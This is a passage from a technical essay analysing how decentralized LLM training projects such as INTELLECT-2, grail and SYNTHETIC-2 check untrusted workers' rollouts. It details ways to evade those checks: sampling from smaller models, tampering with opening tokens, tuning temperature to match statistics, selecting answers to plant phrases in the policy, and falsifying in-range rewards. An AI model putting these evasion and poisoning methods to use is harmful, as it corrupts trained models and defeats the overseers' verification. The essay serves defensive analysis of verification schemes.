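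A dishonest worker can also exploit the rule. If the policy assigns a 15% probability to ending its response after a first solution, an honest worker stops there 15% of the time. A worker who always stops there also passes the check, and biases the training data towards short answers.

### INTELLECT-2's test of token probabilities

INTELLECT-2's other sampling check used the probabilities of all the chosen tokens in an answer. In text sampled from the required model, most of these are close to 1, because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens, and progressively fewer tokens have lower probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues report that text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0.

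The cluster appears because the two models assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Suppose that at some position the right model gives token A 97%, B 2% and C 1%, while the smaller model gives them 55%, 5% and 40%. Over 50 such positions, the validator would expect to find C less than once in text from an honest worker and about 20 times in text from a worker using the smaller model.

Jaghouar and colleagues give no threshold or error rates for this check, so its strength is hard to judge. It should work well against a much smaller model that often disagrees with the right one, but less well against a compressed copy of the right model, which disagrees far less.

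### What miners did in grail-v0

Templar Research found two manipulations in grail's early deployment that both passed the hidden-state proof. Some miners decoded with a smaller model and used the correct one only for prefill. Others changed the first few tokens of the completion, the part of the rollout that the model writes, to insert a shortcut or reveal the answer. Templar Research does not report how many miners used either manipulation, or how much the manipulations harmed the trained model.

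A tampered completion might begin with the final answer instead of the policy's own reasoning. Grail drew its problems from MATH, a public dataset with published solutions, so a miner could look the answer up. With the answer already in the text, the model had no reasoning left to do, and completions became much shorter. Miners probably did this because short completions take less time to generate and grail paid by the number of valid rollouts.

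This may be worse for training than text from a smaller model. Because the tampered completion is correct, GRPO raises the probability of everything in it, including stating a result before working it out. When the policy is later given a new problem without the result, it guesses.

The altered opening is also harder to detect, because the miner can sample honestly from the right model after the first few tokens. The policy then generates nearly all of the text.

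### Grail's percentile test

Grail's validators calculated the probability that the right model gave each submitted token, then summarized those probabilities in one or two numbers. Templar Research tried several measures of a distribution's shape, including skewness, kurtosis and a bimodality coefficient, but most were too noisy or varied too much between prompts and models. The 10th percentile, the value below which a tenth of the probabilities fall, worked best. The median also helped in harder cases.

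Validators applied the test to the whole completion and separately to its opening. Suppose a miner alters six of the first 30 tokens in a 400-token completion. Those six tokens make up 1.5% of the completion, so the 10th percentile of its token probabilities hardly changes. They make up 20% of the 30-token opening, so the 10th percentile there drops to almost zero.

Templar Research says that large models often produce two clusters of probabilities, one of them near zero, while smaller models produce a single cluster near zero. Jaghouar and colleagues instead treat two clusters as the sign of cheating. Their account fits better with how sampling works, since an honest worker seldom draws tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. The disagreement makes little difference to grail's test, which checks for an unusually heavy lower tail in either case.

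### Why one failure was not enough

A miner that failed the hidden-state proof received an immediate temporary ban, because Templar Research had seen practically no false alarms from that check. The percentile test did produce false alarms, since an unusual prompt or a run of unlucky draws can lower the 10th percentile of an honest rollout. Validators therefore recorded each failure of the percentile test as an anomaly and banned a miner only when a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts failed within one window.

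To see how much this helps, suppose that 2% of honest rollouts fail the test and a validator samples 20 rollouts per window (both numbers are invented).

| Miner | Share of rollouts that fail | Banned if 1 of 20 fails | Banned if 5 of 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2% | 33% of windows | 0.004% of windows |
| Tampers with 1 rollout in 20 | 7% | 76% of windows | 1% of windows |
| Uses a smaller model throughout | 60% | Practically always | 99.97% of windows |

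Under the strict rule, an honest miner would lose every third window. Under the lenient rule, it would almost never lose one, and a miner that always uses a smaller model would still be caught immediately. But a miner that tampers with one rollout in 20 would go about 100 windows, or ten hours, between bans. The lenient rule is therefore effective against miners who cut costs on everything they deliver, but gives much less protection against someone who wants to insert a few harmful rollouts.

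### Matching the statistics without sampling honestly

Many different texts have the same average or percentile, and a dishonest worker needs to find only one of them. An easy way to do this is to adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. At 1, the worker samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the worker always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

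Karvonen and colleagues tried the idea on cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_t(y_t)$ over a text. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B in two ways and lowered the temperature until the average matched that of honest text. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance. For Qwen3-8B compressed to 4 bits, the averages matched at a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1.

They did not test grail's percentiles, but a lower temperature shifts those in the same direction, since it removes improbable tokens. Grail's test also flags only drops, so greedy text from the right model would pass easily, even though 16 greedy answers to one prompt would be nearly identical and the policy would learn almost nothing from them.

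Asking workers to report more probabilities does not solve this. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method that Templar Research hopes to borrow from. For each token, the machine returns the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, typically 20, which takes 25 to 31 bytes. A validator recomputes them at ten or more random positions and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a threshold of 0.95, honest machines scored above 0.999, an 8-bit copy about 0.150, and a 1-billion-parameter model about 0.006.

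Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to decoding with a smaller model, which holds if the worker reports the smaller model's log-probabilities. But a worker can pass by running the finished text through the right model and reporting that model's log-probabilities instead. Karvonen and colleagues therefore list LOGIC, along with TOPLOC, among the methods that cannot verify sampling. The same objection applies to grail's requirement that miners report a matching log-probability for each chosen token.

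### Fixing the random numbers

A stronger approach gives the worker no choice over which token is drawn. Computers make "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the project sets the seed, the validator can repeat each draw and see which token the worker should have produced.

The inference software vLLM, which INTELLECT-2's workers used, samples with a method that suits this well, the Gumbel-max trick. The model first gives each token $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The sampler adds a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, scaled by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

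$$y = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Each token is drawn with exactly its assigned probability. If the seed is known, so are the $g_i$, and only rounding differences in the logits can change the result.

Suppose there are three tokens and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Probability | Random number | Worker's logit and total | Validator's logit and total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 0.10 | 2.00, total 2.10 | 2.02, total 2.12 |
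| B | 35% | 0.90 | 1.50, total 2.40 | 1.48, total 2.38 |
| C | 8% | −0.30 | 0.00, total −0.30 | 0.01, total −0.29 |

Both machines pick B. A test of probabilities alone would also accept A, which is more likely, or an occasional C, but either token is wrong when the seed is fixed.

Near-ties need some tolerance. If B's random number were 0.61, the worker's totals for A and B would be 2.10 and 2.11 and the validator's 2.12 and 2.09, so two honest machines would pick different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far the submitted token $y$ falls short of the validator's choice $\hat{y}$:

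$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{y}} + T g_{\hat{y}}) - (\ell_y + T g_y)$$

In the near-tie, $\delta$ is 0.03. A worker who submitted C in the original example would have a $\delta$ of 2.67. The method, Token-DiFR, caps extreme values of $\delta$, then averages over many tokens. The validator calculates each position from the tokens the worker submitted, so one early disagreement does not distort the rest of the comparison. In the Token-DiFR experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

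Replay also improves the check on endings. The end-of-sequence token is sampled like any other, so the validator can accept an ending that had a 6% probability if the replayed draw produces it, and reject one that had a 15% probability if the draw produces a different token.

### TOPLOC v2 in SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), a launch post from 23 June, acknowledges that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling or arbitrary token sequences. TOPLOC v2, which came after INTELLECT-2 had finished, added Gumbel noise that a validator can reproduce.

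The new version also had to check work from models split across machines. SYNTHETIC-2 produced a dataset of worked answers and did not train a policy. Its largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was too big for most contributors' hardware, so each machine ran one stage of the model and sent its hidden states to the next. If the final output passed the check, the validator took this as evidence that every machine had run its stage correctly. If it failed, the validator replayed the proofs stage by stage to find the first faulty machine, rejected the output and took away that machine's reward.

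Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) gives results from 10 July. In three days, 1,253 GPUs generated four million samples. Checking took about a 25th of the computation needed to repeat the inference. TOPLOC v2 led to 37 slashes, which Prime Intellect reports as a false positive rate of 0.000925%.

The calculation counts every slash as a false alarm, so the figure is an upper limit, and an impressive one. The true rate was lower if any of the 37 workers had cheated. The figure doesn't measure how many cheaters got through, since a check that accepted everything would have had no false alarms either. Measuring the detection rate would take deliberate attempts at cheating, and neither post reports any. Both posts announced a paper on the sampling proof.

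### How many tokens a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues did test deliberate deviations. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, or about a million tokens per configuration. The honest runs used two types of GPU and varied the number of GPUs sharing the model. The table shows Token-DiFR's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Scores are again AUC values, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

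| Tokens examined | Wrong seed | Model compressed to 4 bits | Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

It takes at most 100 tokens to detect a machine that ignores its assigned random numbers, and a few hundred to detect one that compresses the model to 4 bits. The experiments did not test using a smaller model to write text for a larger one to read. The smaller model should differ from the right model more than a compressed copy does, so one long answer would probably reveal it.

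The scores look worse for a project that slashes workers. When the researchers considered only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the score fell to 0.977 for 4-bit compression at 300 tokens and to 0.718 for 8-bit intermediate results at 1,000 tokens. Even a 1% rate would produce far too many false alarms for INTELLECT-2, which has 4,096 rollouts per batch. A validator could combine many answers from one worker, but it would then be judging the worker rather than the individual answer.

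In this mixed setting, cross-entropy detected the slight change of temperature but Token-DiFR did not. When the worker and validator used the same GPUs and software, Token-DiFR also detected it, within a few thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such tests together, which takes little extra computation once the validator has the logits.

Averaging scores over a whole text is a poor way to find a few altered opening tokens. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a bug that replaced 1% of sampled tokens with a random choice between the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not detect the bug from the average score, but they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme scores, about one token in 10,000. A planted answer should be easier to detect, because many of its tokens would lie outside the set that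 the sampler can choose from. In honest runs with vLLM, at most about one token in 800 fell outside that set, so several at the start of one completion would be very hard to explain by rounding.

Replay works only if the worker and the validator sample by the same rules. Instead of the Gumbel-max trick, some programs use the inverse transform, which draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose slice of the cumulative probability contains it. The validator has to know which method the worker used. Other software differences matter too. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's program differed from the vLLM reference about as much as runs with 8-bit intermediate results did. Grail encouraged its miners to write their own faster code, and replay would limit how much they could change.

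### Speculative decoding

Templar Research lists speculative decoding among the attacks that grail has "not yet formally eliminated", without further explanation. The term normally refers to a legitimate way of speeding up generation, but Singh and the TOPLOC paper from Prime Intellect both use it for a trick in which a small model generates the text and the right model only processes it.

In legitimate speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the right model checks them in one parallel pass. If the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the right model gives it $p$, the worker accepts it with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, the worker draws a replacement from the tokens the draft model underestimated, in proportion to $p - q$. Suppose the draft model gives A 80% and B 20%, while the right model gives them 60% and 40%. The worker accepts all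 the proposed Bs and three quarters of the proposed As, so A makes up 60% of the output. It replaces the rejected 20% with Bs, which brings B to 40%.

Proper speculative decoding produces tokens with exactly the right distribution. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated this way with as many from ordinary sampling and found no detectable difference. Grail's percentile test therefore cannot detect proper speculative decoding, but this doesn't matter, because the rollouts are as useful for training as any others.

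Careless or dishonest speculative decoding is more of a problem. A worker could accept every draft token to which the right model gives at least 10% probability, without the random rejections. The text would then be biased towards the small model's distribution but contain almost no improbable tokens. The 10th percentile of its token probabilities might even be higher than that of honest text. The hidden-state proof would pass because the right model did process every token. Neither grail's checks nor INTELLECT-2's seem able to rule this out.

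Replay could check that the tokens were sampled from the model, but speculative decoding complicates it. Karvonen and colleagues sketch an untested procedure in which the worker records whether it accepted each token from the draft, drew it after a rejection, or added it after a fully accepted draft. The validator then runs the draft and main models and checks each case against the seed. To do this, it also needs to know which random number the worker used for each decision. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) derives every draw from the request's seed and the token's position, with separate streams for proposing, accepting and redrawing. This arrangement is meant to increase speed, but it would also suit a validator. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for verifying commercial services, excludes the standard form of speculative decoding because the verified logits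 and random numbers do not fully determine its output.

Speculative decoding also changes the rounding, because the right model processes several positions at once. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B with greedy decoding, where speculative and plain decoding should in theory produce identical texts. They did so for all 100 prompts when every pass processed the same number of positions, but 66 of those texts differed from the ones generated one token per pass.

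### The room that near-ties leave

A dishonest worker can exploit the tolerance for near-ties by choosing whichever of two nearly tied tokens it prefers. If 2% of positions allow a choice, a 3,200-token answer has 64 of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much secret information an operator could hide in these choices. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper's detector reduced the amount to less than 0.5%, with false alarms below 1%. This leaves a worker little room to write its own message, though its choice at a single well-placed near-tie can still change the rest of the answer.

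A verifier can remove the tolerance only if the arithmetic is exact. *Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof for inference that is reproducible to the last bit. The verifier recomputes the random numbers and checks the stopping rule. *Seal, Then Sample* covers only greedy decoding, which GRPO cannot use.

Even a perfect replay confirms only that the model produces those tokens for a given prompt and seed. A worker that can choose the prompt or seed could sample several answers from the correct model and select which one to submit.

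## Fixing the task and checking the reward

Workers that choose their own prompts can pass every check on the model and the sampling and still send work of little use. They could answer only easy problems, or answer one problem and submit the same text at every step. In INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, workers and validators therefore computed each worker's tasks with the same formula, from numbers both knew.

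### INTELLECT-2's seed

Jaghouar and colleagues give the formula for the seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{number of submissions for this step}$$

The node address is the number that identifies a worker on the blockchain. The seed starts a random number generator, which selects problems from the dataset of 285,000. A worker with the address 48,271 (real addresses are much longer) uses the seed 1,448,130 for its first file at step 30 and 1,448,131 for its second. At step 31, its first seed is 1,496,401. The validator computes the same seed, draws the same problems and compares them with the prompts in the file.

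Within a step, a worker cannot skip unwanted problems, because its seed stays the same until it submits something. Sending a worthless file to advance the counter would get the worker removed from the pool, so its only other option is to wait for the next step.

The rule also leaves workers little chance to reuse stored answers. If each file holds ten problems, the chance that a new file includes any of ten problems the worker has already answered is about 1 in 2,850. Without the rule, a worker could have sent the same answers for a few steps in a row, since TOPLOC may not distinguish neighbouring versions of the policy.

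INTELLECT-2's trainer discarded groups of answers with equal rewards, so easy problems would have wasted the project's money more than they harmed the model. The project would have paid for and checked files that it then didn't train on. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 answers are right in 85% of groups. At a 95% solve rate, the trainer would still discard 44% of groups.

### Ways around the assignment

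An owner with several addresses receives several sets of problems and can choose to answer only the set it prefers. This is a poor way to get easy work. If 40% of the problems count as easy, about one file in 9,500 contains ten easy ones, so the owner would need thousands of addresses to find such a file at each step.

Choosing an address is a better way to reach one particular problem, for instance to plant a manipulated solution to it. On average, one in 28,500 files of ten problems includes a given problem. Addresses come from cryptographic keys that anyone can generate offline, and everything in the formula is predictable. The owner can therefore try tens of thousands of keys on an ordinary computer and register only one whose address will be assigned the target problem at, say, step 100. The advantage lasts for one file, and how hard it is to gain depends on what the project requires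 of new identities.

Grail prevented this kind of preparation. According to Grail's *Miner Setup*, a guide for participants, the randomness for each window comes from combining a blockchain block's hash with a number from drand, a public service that regularly publishes random numbers. Nobody knows these values far in advance, so a miner cannot register an account to suit them. An owner who already has many accounts can still compare the accounts' assignments once the window opens.

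INTELLECT-2's target lengths may have given workers another way to cheat. At launch, Jaghouar and colleagues planned to give short targets to workers with weak hardware and long ones to workers with strong hardware, so that all would finish at about the same time. Each worker's own software detected and reported its hardware, so an owner who altered that report could have received shorter targets and done less work per answer. The reduction in work would have been smaller than the targets suggest, because the policy never learned to follow them closely. The later technical report says only that the targets came from a small fixed set. If the seed also determined the target, workers could not have cheated this way.

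### A counting error in grail

Workers and validators have to number the groups of rollouts the same way, as well as use the same formula. Grail's miners generated 16 rollouts per problem, and their software dropped the whole group if one of its proofs failed, because validators rejected incomplete groups. But the validators numbered groups by their place in the file. If a miner dropped its third group, the validator treated the fourth as the third and expected the wrong prompt. According to erfanMhi, validators then failed the miner on every prompt check.

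The April 2026 release fixed the error by using the group number that the miner publishes with each group. This protects honest miners, but it also lets a miner skip numbers. The miner could compute the prompts for many group numbers, which takes almost no time, and generate answers only to problems with short solutions. Grail pays miners by the number of valid rollouts, so it would reward this, and the release notes mention no limit on the gaps. INTELLECT-2's counter leaves no gaps, but a worker and a validator whose counts differ by one will disagree about every later task in that step.

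### Submitting only some of the answers

A worker that accepts its assigned problem can still generate more than 16 answers and submit the 16 it prefers. All 16 are authentic, so checking each answer individually cannot reveal that the worker left others out.

The harm depends on how the worker chooses. Suppose it prefers right answers, and leave the length penalty aside. If a share $q$ of the submitted group is right, the right answers together pull the policy towards themselves with a strength of

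$$q \cdot A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{q\,(1-q)}$$

and the wrong answers push it away from themselves equally hard. When the policy solves a quarter of its attempts, a worker that generates 32 answers will have about eight right ones and can submit them with eight wrong ones. The strength rises from 0.43 to 0.50. The direction stays the same on average, because the worker has not chosen among the right answers or among the wrong ones. On a very hard problem, the selection might even help. At a 1% solve rate, 85% of honest groups contain no right answer and teach the policy nothing, while a worker that keeps trying until it has one supplies a useful group.

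Choosing answers by content is more dangerous. Suppose the policy uses a certain phrase in 1% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. A saboteur could submit four right answers that contain the phrase and 12 wrong ones that do not. Training would then reinforce the phrase, as in the attacks of Blagoev and colleagues, except that here the policy generated every word. At a solve rate of 25%, only one answer in 400 is both right and contains the phrase, so the saboteur would have to generate about 1,600 answers to submit 16, 100 times as many as an honest worker. The attack can also only amplify behavior the policy already shows occasionally.

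Jaghouar and colleagues describe rewarding INTELLECT-2's workers for valid batches, with no bonus for right answers, so the workers had little financial reason for either kind of selection.

Choosing answers by length, by contrast, can save a worker money. Suppose half of the policy's answers to a problem take 1,000 tokens and the other half take 5,000. Sixteen honest answers take 48,000 tokens on average. A worker could start 32 answers at once, wait until the 16 short ones finish, and cancel the rest. Each of the 32 would have reached 1,000 tokens by then, for a total of 32,000, a third less. The short answers all end naturally, so they pass the check on endings. The trainer never receives the long answers, which may be the ones that succeed on hard problems. A grail miner using this trick could deliver 50% more rollouts per window, and grail's scores rose more than proportionally with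 output.

Grail's method of choosing training data could also increase the influence of a miner that handpicks its answers. Templar Research reports that each window produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use, so the trainer kept only the groups with the highest scores. The score combined reward per token with the variation of advantages within a group. Groups of short answers with a good mix of right and wrong should score well, and a miner can assemble such groups on purpose. If it delivered a tenth of all rollouts and all its groups scored high enough to be kept, it would supply 30% to 40% of the training data.

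A validator could detect crude selection by comparing workers. If half of all answers to similar problems are long and one worker's 160 answers are all short, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The comparison would miss a saboteur who selects answers by a feature nobody thought to measure. Neither project describes making such a comparison.

A more thorough remedy is to fix the random numbers used for sampling as well as the task. If the project derives a separate seed for each of the 16 answers, a worker that regenerates an answer gets the same text, apart from near-ties. The project can enforce this rule with the replayable sampling that Prime Intellect introduced in SYNTHETIC-2, as long as the worker cannot choose the seed. The worker could still look at the finished answers and withhold them all. In INTELLECT-2 it would then have to give up the file and wait for the next step,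 whereas a grail miner could drop one group and continue with the next.

### Range and format checks

INTELLECT-2's validators also checked that the numbers a worker reported, such as rewards and advantages, were within predefined bounds. Jaghouar and colleagues do not publish the bounds, but the range for rewards had to be wide to accept every honest file, because the length penalty was 0.0003 per token. A right answer of exactly the target length earns 1. A wrong answer with a target of 2,000 tokens that reaches the limit of 32,768 earns about −9.2. In the experiment with shorter answers, the lowest target was 1,000 tokens, so the reward could fall to about −9.5.

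A false reward inside the allowed range can do a lot of damage. Suppose that in the earlier group of four right answers (advantage +1.73) and 12 wrong ones (−0.58), all of the target length, the worker reports a reward of −9.2 for one wrong answer. That answer's advantage falls to −3.81 and that of the right answers falls to +0.57. The advantage of the other 11 wrong answers rises to +0.14, so training would reinforce them. An honest answer that reaches the length limit has the same effect, so the bounds could not exclude such a value without also excluding honest work.

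A validator can check the reward more precisely by counting the answer's tokens. The answer's length and its target length determine the penalty exactly, so only two rewards are possible, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. In the example, every reward has to be 0 or 1, so −9.2 is false. The technical report does not list such a check.

The bounds are more useful for catching invalid numbers. If one reward is infinite or is the value "not a number", the group's mean and all 16 advantages become meaningless, and an update computed from them could ruin the weights. Whether the bounds catch "not a number" depends on how the check is written, because in most programming languages any less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. A program that rejects values below the minimum or above the maximum will therefore accept it, while one that accepts only values between the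 two will reject it.

The bounds on advantages could have been much narrower. In a group of $G$ answers, a normalized advantage cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in absolute value, which is 3.87 for 16 answers. If the trainer computed advantages from the rewards, even a reward of minus one million would give an advantage of only −3.87. If it used the advantages that workers reported, a reported value of 1,000 would outweigh hundreds of honest answers. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say which it used. A validator that has the 16 rewards can recompute the advantages almost instantly.

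The format check was simpler. Workers sent their rollouts as Parquet files, a common format for large tables. Validators confirmed that each file had the right columns and that the trainer's loading program could read it, because a file that crashes the trainer holds up everyone's work. Grail's validators made similar checks and also confirmed that the token numbers were in the vocabulary of the model's tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens and back. A number outside the vocabulary matches no token and can make the model stop with an error.

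### A false reward that stays in range

The cheapest way to mislead the trainer is to send honest text with a false grade. Suppose the policy fails a problem 16 times, all answers have the target length, and the worker changes one reward from 0 to 1. The mean of the group is now 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The altered answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} = 3.87$$

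and each of the other 15 answers has an advantage of −0.26. All 16 rewards and all 16 advantages are values that an honest group could have. The altered answer has the largest advantage that a group of 16 allows, so the trainer reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as it would a rare success.

In practice the answers would differ in length, so the honest rewards would vary more and the false one would give a smaller advantage. If the length penalties have a standard deviation of 0.3, corresponding to 1,000 tokens, and the altered answer has an average penalty, its advantage is about +2.4.

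The filter for groups with equal rewards makes this worse. Without the false reward, the trainer would have discarded the group. With it, the group counts towards the batch. Suppose the trainer discards half of all honest groups, and a worker that supplies a tenth of the groups makes sure that none of its own have equal rewards. That worker then fills 18% of the batch. (Jaghouar and colleagues explain the filter in terms of right and wrong answers. A filter on the total reward, including the length penalty, would rarely discard anything, because 16 answers seldom earn exactly the same penalty.)

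A worker could also reverse every grade. In a group with four right answers out of 16, the right ones would then have an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58, so training would push the policy toward wrong answers. Reversing the grades takes no more work than honest generation, but the worker wouldn't earn more by doing it because payment did not depend on the grades. A worker who submitted reversed grades would therefore probably be a saboteur or have a faulty grading program.

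### Who runs the grader

In INTELLECT-2, the workers ran the grading programs. For code, this meant running programs the policy wrote against the tests. Jaghouar and colleagues used a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do to the machine, and considered it sufficient for simple algorithmic puzzles. The sandbox protects the worker's machine from the policy's code, but the machine's owner controls everything outside the sandbox and can still change the result.

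A program that passed only some of its tests earned no reward, so that the policy would not benefit from memorizing the public ones. This guarded against cheating by the policy, but a worker that reported the result itself could falsely claim that a program had passed.

The technical report's list of validator checks does not include running the grader again. If the list is complete, a false reward inside the bounds would have passed. Repeating the grading would have taken little computation for the roughly 91% of problems that were mathematical. Validators had the problem, the answer and the published solution, and a program can compare the answer with the solution without a GPU. Only the 9% that were programming problems would have required validators to run unknown code, for an average of about 370 of the 4,096 answers in a batch.

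There is no sign that anyone exploited the gap, but the training records are weak evidence that no one did. Jaghouar and colleagues report that task rewards rose significantly in both experiments, but those rewards came from the workers, so false grades could also have raised them.

In grail-v0, validators recomputed the rewards for the rollouts they examined. According to Templar Research, the prompt had to match the miner's assignment, and the reward and success figures had to match the validator's own. A miner that changed a reward from 0 to 1 would fail if the validator picked that rollout. RL Swarm went further, since each receiving node graded every answer it used.

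Recomputing rewards works best when the grader always gives the same result. Checking a mathematical answer against the solution meets this condition, but code tests often have a time limit, and a program that runs close to the limit may pass on one machine and fail on another. Grail later concentrated on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of short Python tasks, which should rarely cause such mismatches.

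### Probabilities that the trainer computes itself

During training, GRPO's optimizer divides each token's current probability by its probability before the update and weights the advantage by this ratio. If a token's probability was 40% and is now 44%, the ratio is 1.1. If a worker could report the earlier probability as 4%, the ratio would be 11. For answers with a negative advantage, standard GRPO sets no upper limit on the ratio, so the optimizer would push that token's probability down ten times as strongly.

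INTELLECT-2's trainer recomputed the probabilities itself by running the rollouts through the policy at the start of each training step. It used the results as the earlier probabilities, so every ratio began at exactly 1. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4 for answers with a negative advantage.

Recomputing the probabilities prevents workers from lying about them, but it also means the trainer treats every text as if the current policy had just written it, even though the real author was a version at least two steps old. The same applies to a planted sentence. Even a token to which the policy gives a one-in-a-million chance starts with a ratio of 1 and receives the answer's full advantage, so the method does not reduce the weight of text that the policy is very unlikely to write.

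Later documentation for PRIME-RL, Prime Intellect's training software, defines the ratio differently. It divides by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout, which accounts for the lag. In an open network, the trainer would then depend again on the probabilities that workers report. A worker that reported half the true probability for a token would double that token's weight, as long as the ratio stayed below the cap. The trainer could instead use the probabilities that the validator already computes in its prefill with the older weights, but only for rollouts that a validator had checked.

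Grail's miners did report their log-probabilities, and validators compared them with their own. In the version that erfanMhi released in April 2026, the validator examines 32 token positions and calculates at each

$$d = e^{|\log p_{\text{validator}} - \log p_{\text{miner}}|} - 1$$

A value of 0.10 means the two probabilities differ by 10%. The rollout passes if the median of the 32 values is at most 0.10. In 430,650 honest trials on different GPUs, the highest median was 0.066, so none failed.

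Because the check uses the median, it tolerates occasional rounding errors but also misses occasional false values. Up to 15 of the 32 values can be wrong by any amount, and the median will still fall within the range of the honest ones. A miner that falsified 5% of its log-probabilities would typically have one or two false values in the sample and would almost always pass. The check is therefore suited to catching a miner that reports another model's probabilities throughout. A trainer that used the reported values would need its own limit on the ratio to contain the effect of isolated false ones.

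## Random audits, rejection and penalties

In INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, validators checked random samples of the submitted work, which saved computation. If prefill is as fast as Karvonen and colleagues estimate, checking one rollout in ten takes only 2% to 3% as much machine time as producing all ten.

The other nine rollouts enter training unchecked, so the project has to make cheating unprofitable on average. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that random sampling does this. Workers don't know which rollouts a validator will check, so they have to be honest on all of them to be sure of collecting the reward and avoiding the penalty. Whether this works depends on how often validators check and how much a caught worker loses.

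### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a validator audits each file with probability $p$ and recognizes every bad file it audits. A worker gains $g$ from a bad file that gets through and loses $L$ when the validator catches one. Compared with honest work, a bad file earns on average

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,L$$

Cheating fails to pay when this is negative, that is, when $pL > (1-p)\,g$, or

$$L > \frac{1-p}{p}\, g$$

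If validators audit 10% of files ($p = 0.1$), the loss $L$ must exceed $9g$. A worker that cheats on every file gets nine through, on average, before a validator catches it, so one penalty has to outweigh nine gains. If validators audit half of all files, a loss slightly above $g$ is enough. If they audit 1%, the loss has to exceed $99g$.

Missing bad files during audits weakens deterrence in the same way as auditing fewer files. If the validator recognizes only half of the bad files it audits, a 10% audit rate deters cheating no better than a 5% rate with a perfect check, and $L$ must exceed $19g$.

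When the penalty is fixed, the same condition gives the lowest audit rate that deters:

$$p > \frac{g}{g + L}$$

If a caught worker loses nothing, the right-hand side is 1, and even auditing every file only reduces the worker's expected gain from cheating to zero.

Large penalties also put honest workers at risk, because a validator will occasionally reject their files by mistake. Such mistakes are rare when few files are audited, but an honest worker who is penalized loses many times what a cheater could have gained from one file.

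### Whole files or a few rollouts from each

A validator with enough compute to check a tenth of the work can either check every rollout in a tenth of the files or check a tenth of the rollouts in every file. If a file holds 160 rollouts, the second option means checking 16 of them.

| Bad rollouts in the file | Chance of detection when checking 10% of files in full | Chance of detection when checking 16 rollouts in every file |
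|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 10% | 83% |
| 160 | 10% | 100% |

A validator can check every rollout in some files or some rollouts in every file. For the same number of rollouts checked, both methods take the same amount of computing, but the second catches a worker that always uses a smaller model as soon as it submits its first file. The second method is no better at catching a worker that plants a single bad rollout. Jaghouar and colleagues mention skipping some batches in one passage and verifying "only subsets of submitted data" in another, but they don't specify which method INTELLECT-2 used or what share of the work its validators examined.

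### Someone who accepts the loss

The deterrence condition assumes that the worker wants to make a profit, but a saboteur may be willing to lose the deposit in order to do damage. The project doesn't know how much the damage is worth to the saboteur, so it can't be confident that any value of $L$ is high enough.

If the saboteur is willing to lose the deposit, only the audit rate protects the model. At $p = 0.1$, a first bad file has a 90% chance of getting through, whatever the size of the deposit. Eviction limits further damage. On average, nine bad files would get through before one is caught. With 160 rollouts per file, they would contain 1,440 rollouts, about a third of one INTELLECT-2 batch. This limit holds only if the saboteur cannot return under a new identity, which depends on the project's admission rules.

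### How INTELLECT-2 accepted or rejected a file

A worker uploaded its file to the project's storage through a signed URL, a web address with a cryptographic signature that permits the upload. The upload triggered the validators' checks, and the trainer read only the files they accepted.

Validation typically finished within a minute, which Jaghouar and colleagues attribute to prefill and random sampling. When a file was accepted, the rollouts outside the sample went into training without a full check.

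Checking work before training on it added little delay. In the experiment with shorter answers, the trainer was still processing the previous batch while workers and validators assembled the next one. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that letting workers lag four or five steps behind the trainer would keep the remaining validation time from delaying training.

When the project rejected a worker's file, it slashed the worker and evicted it from the pool. The relay servers' firewalls accepted connections only from active pool members, so an evicted worker could no longer download new weights. It could keep generating rollouts with its old copy, but the project typically rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated weights.

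The project also removed workers that had merely gone offline. Each worker sent regular status signals, called heartbeats, and lost its registration if it missed too many. It could then register again and wait for a new invitation. A count of all removals would therefore overstate how many workers were caught submitting bad files.

### What a slashed worker lost
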